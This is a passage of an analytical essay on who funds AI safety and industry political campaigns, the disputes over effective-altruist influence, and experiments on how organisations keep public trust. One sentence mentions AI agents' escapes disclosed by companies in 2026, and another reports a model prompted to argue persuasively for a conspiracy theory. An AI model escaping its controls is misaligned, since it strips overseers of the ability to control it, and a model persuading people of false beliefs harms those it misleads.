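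| Innovation Council Action | President Trump's AI agenda | $100 million planned | None named | No |

The total for Public First Action comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, which also reports that Anthropic had given nothing more after its first $20 million. Public First Action supports candidates of both parties through separate PACs.

Leading the Future's largest backers are the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gives with his wife. OpenAI says it has "no corporate affiliation" with the group and has not funded it, though Obsolete is sceptical. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the launch of Leading the Future's offshoot, Build American AI, which wants Congress to set the rules instead of the states. Leading the Future annoyed the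 White House by supporting Democrats as well as Republicans. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* explains that Trump's allies saw a new group, Innovation Council Action, as the solution. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* reports that David Sacks, who had recently stepped down as Trump's AI adviser, endorsed it.

Both sides also pay for social media content. An agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video presenting China's AI progress as a threat, according to a *WIRED* report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make content about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

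The sharpest criticism of Public First Action came from within the AI safety field. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that the group had sent its super PACs at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors. Anthropic had given the group $20 million but earmarked it so that it could not be used to influence federal elections. The $5.5 million must therefore have come from other donors, whom Public First Action declined to name. Leading the Future named all the donors to its own super PAC. Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who had openly given $500,000 to Public First Action's side, said that the group's use of a nonprofit to shield donors "seems pretty standard".

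He is right that it's standard, but Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. A group that wants AI companies to open their records will struggle to explain why voters can't know who paid for its advertisements. It could fix this by naming every donor whose money goes to a super PAC. Donors who want privacy could still pay for its educational work.

In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups before the 2026 midterms. It does not present either side as acting for the public, and it puts Anthropic's gift in the same category as Brockman's.

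### From $1 billion to $43 billion

In November 2025 Sacks, then still at the White House, wrote that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces his funding figures to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who estimates that a few donors tied to effective altruism have put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. Sacks also cited polling from that year's Stanford AI Index, in which 83% of Chinese respondents saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% of Americans, and blamed "propaganda money" for the difference. But in the same polling the share was 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands, two countries where these donors have spent far less.

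Within six months, the figure in circulation had grown to $43 billion. It comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative group. The report came out in late April 2026, according to the group's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). The group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, reaches the total by adding two amounts he attributes to the donors, $5.9 billion already "deployed" and another $37.8 billion "publicly committed."

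The larger sum is an estimate of what seven people might give away one day. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. A few weeks before Buzzetti's report, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated what that could mean, using a *Forbes* estimate that each of them owns 1.8% of the company and a valuation of $380 billion:

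7 × 80% × 1.8% × $380 billion ≈ $38.3 billion.

Transformer rounded each founder's share down to $5.4 billion before multiplying by seven, which gives $37.8 billion. Buzzetti gives exactly the same figure, so he probably took it from Transformer or repeated the calculation. The founders cannot spend this money until they sell their shares, are not legally required to keep the pledge, and have not said which causes will get the money.

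Donors have actually given the $5.9 billion, but to every kind of cause. About two-thirds of it, $3.9 billion, is everything Coefficient had granted, including money for malaria medicines and bed nets, scientific research and farm animal welfare. TNW reports that about half of the $2 billion Coefficient expects to give in 2026 is for global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Buzzetti counts $611 million in political donations, 1.4% of the headline number.

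Buzzetti went further in his press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, than in his own summary. He wrote that the groups had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes" and that Anthropic's founders had pledged $40 billion to "manipulate American public opinion". But the spending included bed nets for children in Malawi, which are not a left-wing cause, and the founders pledged their money to charity, not propaganda. The press release also gives 99.8% as the share of donations to Democrats from Anthropic's founders, board and staff, while the summary gives the same figure for the whole donor network.

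Several of Buzzetti's smaller claims are sound. Moskovitz is a major Democratic donor, and Buzzetti counts $135 million from him to Democrats and nothing to Republicans. Coefficient does dominate the field, and the fellowships exist. But taking a salary from a fellowship does not show that a fellow holds EA views, so the funding alone does not establish his claim that the fellowships have "embedded EA-aligned personnel" across government.

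Buzzetti's group has interests too. It is itself a 501(c)(4), and it shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees, according to Pixel Envy. But the group also campaigned in 2023 and 2024 for candidates to refuse donations from technology companies, according to the Wikipedia article *Bull Moose Project*, so it is not simply a front for the industry.

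The accusations continued through the autumn. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, questioned the independence that most such groups claim. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Groups with the same donors and similar beliefs do talk to one another, and some plan campaigns together, as industry groups do. But Weiss-Blatt's own map of the field contains hundreds of separate organisations, and shared vocabulary is poor evidence that someone directs them all.

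### The foreign-influence charge

On 18 May 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that mainly promotes cryptocurrency, published *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI*. The author, Sam Lyman, had been a Treasury adviser and, before that, public policy director at Riot Platforms, a company that builds infrastructure for digital assets and AI. He describes three channels of influence: Chinese and Russian state media, a network of left-wing nonprofits funded by the Shanghai-based American Neville Roy Singham, and foreign billionaires who give to American advocacy groups.

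Lyman writes mostly about opposition to data centres, and he never names Coefficient. He connects this opposition to AI risk through a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026. Two of the four speakers were Chinese academics with government roles, and Lyman calls the panel the culmination of an influence campaign. His evidence is that both men had often appeared in Chinese state media. That is a fair reason to listen to them carefully, but it doesn't show that Beijing arranged the invitation. People who fear an AI catastrophe have their own reason to invite Chinese experts, since neither the US nor China can prevent one alone.

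Lyman's funding figures, like Buzzetti's, look smaller on closer inspection. He writes that foreign-linked charities have put more than $2 billion into American advocacy. He puts the amount for 12 organisations that oppose data centres at $39 million, about 2% of that total, and those organisations also work on other issues. He also finds it suspicious that Sanders introduced a bill 107 days after more than 230 groups signed a letter asking for something similar, but groups sign such letters because they want a bill.

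Independent researchers found little to support the larger theory. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "We haven't found much" (*The theory taking the rich by storm*, Michigan Public, 2026). Graphika, a social media analysis company, concluded that Americans were leading the online argument about data centres, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their own community, many of them presumably because of their electricity bills rather than Chinese influence.

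The one real Chinese operation used ChatGPT to produce posts against data centres. OpenAI banned the accounts, which were probably run by a Chinese company, and "found no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own accounts. OpenAI builds data centres and so had reason to exaggerate the threat, which makes its finding more believable.

On 21 July six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate. Their letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), cites OpenAI's report first and then relies heavily on Lyman's. It omits OpenAI's finding that the posts had little reach. The members name Singham and a small socialist party, and ask whether groups lobbying on AI should register as foreign agents. They do not name any AI safety funder or claim that China pays for warnings about AI catastrophe.

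Such a theory can be used against local critics. When residents opposed the investor Kevin O'Leary's giant data centre in Utah, he said he had found two Chinese-backed "cells" in the state. One was Alliance for a Better Utah, whose annual revenue is about $200,000. Its communications director told NPR that the staff laughed at the accusation.

### Who founded Humans First

Humans First presents itself as a conservative grassroots movement against the big AI companies. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally in Washington on 6 January 2021. In *The Dossier*, Jordan Schachtel called the group a fake movement that effective altruists had built to infiltrate the right. *The Dossier*'s *Astroturf and EA Dollars* points out that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated Humans First and that its website did not mention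 them.

Schachtel is right about the founding. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* confirms that Zhang and Agarwal incorporated Humans First in January 2026 and that the Center for AI Safety lent it money. The centre had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy by early 2024. The group began with a left wing and a right wing, then rebranded in April as purely conservative under Kremer, partly because of the criticism of its origins.

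Kremer told the Washington Examiner that her group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. She also said, "I'm not for sale" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Her denial may be accurate, but she later told Transformer that Humans First had not repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was.

The rest of Schachtel's case is weaker. His claim that the group's real purpose is censorship doesn't fit the letter it released in May, which asked Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. That proposal concerns dangerous abilities, not opinions. The protesters are also real. At a Humans First event in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter saw more than 30 people march against a local data centre through wildfire smoke and heavy rain. They disagreed about party politics,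 and few knew anything about Humans First beyond its name. The local organiser learned only that day who Kremer was.

Professionals started Humans First, and people with their own grievances joined. The founders could have avoided most of the scandal by putting two sentences about the Center for AI Safety and its loan on the website at launch. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, which campaigns for the opposite policy and does not name its donors.

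### Coefficient's replies

When Sacks made his accusation, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson told *Fortune* that AI had enormous potential as well as "some unprecedented risks", and that the organisation supported nonpartisan work on them. Coefficient declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer asked about the movement's influence in April 2026. In September, Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, told its chief executive, Alexander Berger, that people saw Coefficient as the "Anthropic Foundation". "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger answered, adding that it lacked the "personal stakes" of others in the quarrel.

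Coefficient was funding AI safety six years before Anthropic existed, so it can't have started as the company's tool. But Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Smith also expects Coefficient to be one of the two main channels for money from Anthropic's and OpenAI's newly rich staff. Berger's answer is about Coefficient's intentions, so it doesn't address the critics' better point, which is that these ties exist whatever anyone intends.

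Berger argues more broadly that philanthropists can pay for safety research before governments are ready, and that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. The Hugging Face investigation supports him, because Redwood Research could not have done it without donors. He also thinks philanthropy suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical case but which most people would not vote for. That argument works well for research and farm animal welfare, but it is awkward for changing laws that bind everyone, since a majority is supposed to agree to those.

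Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told *Fortune* that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the donors worry about extinction. If the donors were paying to shape public opinion, they don't seem to have spread their own fears. Adelstein added that wealthy people's belief in a risk "isn't an argument against it". He is right, but their belief is a reason to check the evidence with people they don't pay. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports critics' view that the administration's attacks distract from the public's growing concern about AI.

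### How this compares with pandemic money

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security once expected Open Philanthropy to supply two-thirds of its budget, and AI safety as a whole now depends on the same donor, since renamed Coefficient, to about the same degree. In both fields, readers can easily mistake grantees for independent voices. An article that quotes RAND, CSET and Redwood Research may seem to cite three separate sources that agree, but Coefficient has funded all three. Even if the donor never told any of them what to say, it chose them partly because it already liked how they thought, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

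Coefficient publishes most of its grants, so people can discover these connections. EcoHealth's leaders did far more damage by not declaring theirs. Public First Action and Humans First are at greatest risk of repeating that mistake, and their critics can promise readers to reveal something hidden.

EcoHealth's money came from taxpayers, so federal auditors could trace where it went. Inspectors general can't audit Coefficient's grants that way, and voters can't remove Moskovitz. Private money protects research from political revenge, such as the cancellation of EcoHealth's grant. But the public has no say in how donors spend it, even when they spend it to influence public policy.

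In the planned-outbreak stories, the supposed profiteers were companies selling the remedy, such as vaccine makers, whereas Anthropic funds warnings about its own product. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down, as even Pirate Wires (2026), a hostile publication, acknowledges. Warnings against one's own interest usually deserve extra belief, but this case is less clear because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

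### Do the warnings serve Anthropic?

Regulatory capture means that an industry or its leading firms get rules written to their own advantage. Sacks has accused Anthropic of "sophisticated" regulatory capture. He says the company frightens officials into passing rules that it can afford to follow and its smaller competitors can't.

Suppose, for example, that a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year in staff and audits. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion, but a quarter of revenue for a start-up that brings in $20 million. A large company can also ask lawmakers to require what it already does. Anthropic already has a safety policy, so a law requiring one would cost it little.

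Lawmakers can prevent much of this by exempting small companies. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For those developers, the $5 million in the example would be less than 1% of revenue. A law like this does little to keep start-ups out, and Anthropic is one of the few companies SB 53 fully covers.

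The behaviour of other large companies also counts against the theory. If strict rules protected incumbents, OpenAI's president and the biggest AI investors should be funding the push for them, but they fund Leading the Future instead. Anthropic may be the only company that expects to gain, because buyers who worry about safety may prefer a company known for it. But its opponents are also seeking a legal advantage. A weak federal standard that cancels stricter state laws would benefit them, and economists would call that capture too.

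A subtler version of the charge comes from people who want much stricter rules than Anthropic does. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder can turn down a protest group for many reasons, and Elmore has a stake in the dispute. But Karnofsky has publicly argued for measures that reduce risk and "don't slow [the companies] down". He has also noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

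That money can change the field even if everyone involved is honest. If thousands of Anthropic shareholders give to groups they find sensible, groups that test models and advise companies will grow, while those that want to shut the companies down will stay small. A decade later, the experts whom officials consult would mostly favour rules that Anthropic finds acceptable. Another problem, TNW points out, is that the new donors' wealth depends on AI share prices. After a crash, outside investigators would lose funding just when companies under pressure had the most reason to cut corners.

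METR has the best protection against this so far. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its "actual and perceived" impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI had published no policy on gifts from these companies' employees when Transformer asked, and they will need one before the shares go on sale.

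## What experiments show about keeping and regaining trust

METR turns down some donations to protect its reputation for impartiality, and Peter Sandman thinks health officials should have admitted what they didn't know. Unlike polls, experiments can test whether such remedies work. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a message and then ask how much they trust its author.

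They often report the result as an effect size, written *d*: the gap between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, the chance that a random person from the more trusting group trusts the author more than a random person from the other group is

Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When *d* is 0 the chance is 50%. It is about 56% when *d* is 0.2, which researchers usually call small, and 71% when *d* is 0.8, which they call large.

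### Admitting uncertainty

Officials have little reason for their common fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent, as long as they express the doubt as a number, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that an official report put British unemployment at 1,484,000. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read, instead of a range, that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

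Pooling the four experiments gives these effects, compared with stating the number alone:

| Wording | Trust in the number (d) | Trust in the source (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If one person were picked at random from each group, the person who saw only the estimate would trust it more than the person who saw the vague warning in about 65% of cases, and more than the person who saw the range in about 54%. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number. The team then added a range to the unemployment rate in a live *BBC News* article, and the 1,531 readers who answered the team's questions trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as before. But those readers already trusted the statisticians a good deal, and few people find the unemployment rate frightening.

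COVID was a harder test of whether communicating uncertainty lowers trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the pandemic. Adding a range to the share of older patients who needed hospital care lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. A second experiment, with 2,309 Britons, included a forecast of 591 deaths a day for the coming week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 did not significantly lower trust in the forecast or the forecasters. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a scenario such as *AI 2027*, but its forecast covered one week rather than several years.

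Neither team found that admitting uncertainty raised trust. Participants' reactions also varied, which the averages don't show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

The benefit appears later, when the expert turns out to be wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) reports a November 2020 experiment in which 328 British adults imagined a government representative announcing a vaccine. In one version, he said it was 60% effective and would significantly drive down infections. In the other, he said it was 50–70% effective, explained why he couldn't be more precise, and said it would "hopefully" drive down infections. Everyone then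 read that, according to the best research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

The two groups trusted the representative equally at first. After the bad news, trust fell in both, but it ended up lower among those who had heard the confident version (*d* = 0.34). The cautious representative lost less trust even though he was wrong too, since 40% lies outside his range. The experiment changed the range and the tone together, so we can't tell which one helped, and the announcement was imaginary. Still, the scenario resembles what happened with masks, when Jerome Adams said flatly that they were not effective and the CDC recommended face coverings five weeks later.

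Experts can also express too much doubt. In 2025 the CDC replaced a web page stating that vaccines do not cause autism with one stating that a link could not be ruled out. In an experiment reported in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (Böhm, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), nearly 3,000 Americans read either the old or the new text. Those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier and trusted the CDC less, and CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the effect was similar whatever their politics. The researchers accept openness about uncertainty but want the doubt to be proportionate to the whole body of evidence, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026).

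That standard is harder to apply to advanced AI because experts disagree widely about how dangerous it is and the evidence doesn't settle the question. A forecasting group can at least publish its range of estimates. The experiments suggest that a group with no estimate, such as RAND for its exercise, may lose some trust by saying so, but the alternative is to invent one.

### Telling people unwelcome facts

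Officials can admit uncertainty about a number fairly easily, but describing a vaccine's drawbacks is harder when they want people to get vaccinated. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, tested the effect of disclosing such drawbacks on more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. Some read vague, reassuring descriptions of a vaccine, while others read specific facts, either good or bad.

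Learning about the drawbacks made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. An official in the middle of an epidemic might reasonably hesitate over this trade-off. But vague communication did not raise acceptance, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

Anthony Fauci faced a similar choice when he gave a herd immunity figure lower than the one he believed, for fear of discouraging people. His figure was specific, so the experiment doesn't test what he did, but it undermines the assumption that a soothing message at least gets more people vaccinated.

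Petersen argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that "openness ensures long-term trust", and that this trust matters in the next health crisis. This is plausible, but the experiments measured what people said they would do about one vaccine, and nobody has followed the participants into another epidemic. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* offers weaker support from a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those felt that key information had been missing. The survey relied on people's own accounts of what changed their minds, which may be wrong.

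### Taking political sides

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) showed half of 4,260 Americans a summary of the endorsement, while the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

Trump supporters who saw the endorsement thought *Nature* much less well informed (*d* = −0.85) and less impartial (*d* = −0.63). Zhang then offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who had read about the design asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23% of those who had read about the endorsement. The endorsement also slightly lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general. Biden supporters gained only a little trust in the journal, and hardly anyone changed their view of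 either candidate.

The damage was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure *Nature* had made one. An endorsement therefore does the most damage to a group that people assume is neutral. *Political endorsements by scientific journals reduce public trust in research* (Petrova, 2026) describes a newer study in which endorsements lowered trust among moderates as well as conservatives.

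Zhang tested people only once, so the effect may fade, and he could not say whether it extends to organisations other than journals. He also cites an earlier experiment by John Kotcher and colleagues in which climate scientists lost little or no credibility by arguing for particular policies. If the same holds for AI, a research group risks much less by supporting a safety law than by supporting a candidate. Public First Action backs candidates from both parties, but none of these experiments shows whether that protects its allies' reputation for neutrality.

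Other experiments varied who endorsed the vaccine. In October 2020, according to *Endorsements vs. information*, an endorsement by Donald Trump reduced Americans' intention to take a COVID vaccine by more than 9 percentage points on average. An endorsement by Fauci raised it by 5.5 points, and the effect did not differ by party. But in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021), unvaccinated Trump voters who were shown a video of Trump recommending the vaccine were more likely to say they would take it.

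The two results are compatible because the second experiment included only Trump voters (387 of them) and took place after he had left office. A partisan messenger may persuade his own side while putting off others. Both experiments measured intentions to vaccinate, so they don't show whether the organisation that recruits such a messenger gains or loses trust.

### Disclosing an interest

EcoHealth's president did serious damage by failing to declare his links to Wuhan, but declaring an interest can also reduce trust. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. Some summaries listed a drug company as the funder, some listed NIH, and some listed no funder. The doctors had less confidence in company-funded trials, even rigorously designed ones, and the odds that they would prescribe the drug were about half those for an NIH-funded trial.

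Disclosing funding is partly meant to make readers more cautious, but the doctors marked down good studies along with weak ones. An AI risk group that names Coefficient Giving as a funder on its first page should expect some readers to mark down its good work too.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also change how the person who discloses it behaves. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers advise others on the value of the coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when their listeners guessed too high. These advisers exaggerated more if the listeners knew about the payment, perhaps because the advisers felt they had given fair warning. The listeners didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration. So disclosure doesn't replace having someone without a stake check the work.

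The more relevant comparison for EcoHealth is between an interest that a group declares and one that an opponent exposes. Research on mock juries comes close to testing this. Kipling Williams and colleagues found in 1993 that mock jurors were less likely to convict a defendant with a criminal record if his own lawyer mentioned it before the prosecution did. A courtroom is very different from a journal's letters page, but the result supports declaring an awkward fact that critics are likely to find.

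### Warning people and correcting beliefs

Prebunking means warning people of a misleading claim or technique before they meet it. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues reported tests of short videos explaining common tricks, such as scapegoating and false choices. They ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and questioned more than 22,000 users. Those who had seen a video were about 5 percentage points better at recognising the trick it described. The gain is small, but the method is cheap and reaches millions. People who recognise a trick may still not believe the organisation being accused.

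A 2017 experiment by Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas is more relevant to the planned-outbreak theory. They gave people arguments against vaccine conspiracy theories either before or after the theories themselves. People became more willing to vaccinate an imaginary child only when the arguments came first. This supports explaining the choice of virus when announcing an exercise, instead of waiting for a rumour.

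The wider evidence is thin. *Conspiracy narratives and vaccine hesitancy*, a review, found 12 studies of ways to counter vaccine conspiracy beliefs. Only two tested prebunking, and three of the 12 found no effect. In 2023 Cian O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of ways to counter conspiracy beliefs on any subject. They concluded that most methods did not work and that teaching people to think critically worked best.

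The most impressive results come from conversations with AI. For a study published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. Some discussed their theory, while the others discussed something unrelated. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted for at least two months. About a quarter of the believers no longer leaned towards the theory.

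The model could respond to each person's own evidence, which a press statement cannot do. In later work the team found that the effect depended on facts, and that it held when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. These findings suggest that NTI's page of questions and answers is a better approach than the British government's remark about "conspiracy theory nonsense". They also suggest that people who believe outbreaks are planned can be reached, although reducing a strong belief by a fifth leaves most of it in place.

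The same technique can do harm. In experiments reported in 2026, Costello and colleagues told a model to argue *for* a conspiracy theory, and it was about as persuasive as a model arguing against one. An AI company accused of staging an incident would also struggle to use the technique credibly, because its own chatbot is not an independent source.

### Which AI warnings move people?

Research on AI messages has mostly examined what will make people act, rather than what keeps or regains their trust. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four messages.

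Messages about jobs did best, then messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

This method ranks messages against one another, so some theme had to come last even if people found all six persuasive. Without a control group, it can't show that any message changed people's minds, and it didn't measure whether they trusted the sender. A single message can also lower its whole theme's ranking, as one about an AI therapist that made someone doubt "what's even real anymore" did for mental health. Only three messages covered existential risk, so their wording could have affected that theme's ranking too.

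The paper's summary also slightly overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", when it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Elsewhere, Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, so people can worry about a danger without wanting to sign a petition about it.

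The test of the messages took place before AI companies disclosed their agents' 2026 escapes. A loss of control may now seem less abstract, so someone should repeat the test.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, as some critics claim. In experiments with 10,800 British and American adults, published in 2025, they showed some participants news headlines about catastrophic AI risks. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which already concerned all the groups more. So a campaigner who mentions extinction probably doesn't distract from concerns about jobs, though the headlines came from news outlets rather than an advocacy group.

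### Leading with everyday harms

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk mainly about harms people already feel. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes this case, noting that a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns about extinction, told Transformer that the movement must "take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks that lost jobs and data centres are symptoms of a few unaccountable people gaining enormous power.

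Anton Leicht, a commentator also featured in Transformer, opposes building a popular movement. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and worries that a badly run movement could lose both. He also expects a coalition that takes up everyone's grievances to drop the issue of extinction when bargaining over a law begins.

A further objection comes from the pandemic. Sandman criticised officials for choosing what to say by its effect on listeners. A campaigner who worries about extinction but talks about chatbots and children because that theme scores better is doing something similar. If supporters learned that the campaign was really meant to serve another goal, the campaigner could face the same suspicion that Fauci did over his herd immunity figures.

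The comparison is not exact. Fauci gave a figure he thought too low, while a campaigner who talks about jobs may believe everything they say. All advocates choose what to emphasise, and McCoy apparently thinks that the everyday and catastrophic harms have the same cause. Trippenbach and colleagues have also published their strategy. They want campaigners to use concern about immediate harms to win rules, such as independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Those rules could help the people who asked for them.

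A group treats its supporters fairly if it would want the policy even if the policy did nothing about extinction, and if it tells them what else it fears. A group that campaigns for child safety and then trades it away for a law on superintelligence has used the parents who supported it. Saying "we worry about your job, and we also think this technology could kill us all" misleads nobody, though the second half may put some people off, much as the drawbacks of a vaccine did in Petersen's experiments. Hoes and Gilardi's results give no reason to think it would make people care less about the threat to jobs.

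Some evidence therefore suggests that leading with everyday harms gets attention, but none yet shows that it earns trust. Leicht's prediction about the bargaining is also untested, and no survey experiment could settle it.

### Small groups, exercises and lost trust

Most of these experiments concern governments, doctors or a famous journal, which people already had opinions about. Few people have heard of METR or the AI Futures Project, so one message might change their view of such a group much more, or they might forget it within a week. Officials, journalists and donors matter more to these groups than the general public does, but Kesselheim's doctors are the only professional audience in these experiments.

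Nearly all of the experiments measured how an organisation keeps or loses trust, and almost none studied how it regains trust after a real failure, such as EcoHealth's late report. None tested an apology, which Sandman recommends. Costello's conversations weakened false beliefs, but that doesn't show that people came to trust those they had blamed.

Better wording may also do little for legitimacy. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) describes a survey of 4,262 British adults by King's College London and the charity Sense about Science. Trust in scientists depended less on how expert people thought they were than on whether people felt they were "on the side of people like them". Overall, 63% gave scientists a high trust rating, but only 34% gave one to scientists working in private companies. A survey can't show what would change those feelings, but someone who thinks an AI risk group works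 for Anthropic or a distant billionaire probably won't trust it more because it gives a well-chosen numerical range.

Exercises would be easy to study. Researchers could show some people an ordinary announcement of a fictional outbreak or AI attack, and show others one that explains who paid, who took part and why the organisers chose that threat. Both groups would then see a post claiming that the exercise proves a plot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (*d* = 0.2) at the usual standard of significance, each group would need about

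2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392 people.

Fewer than 800 people would be enough, about a third as many as Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited.
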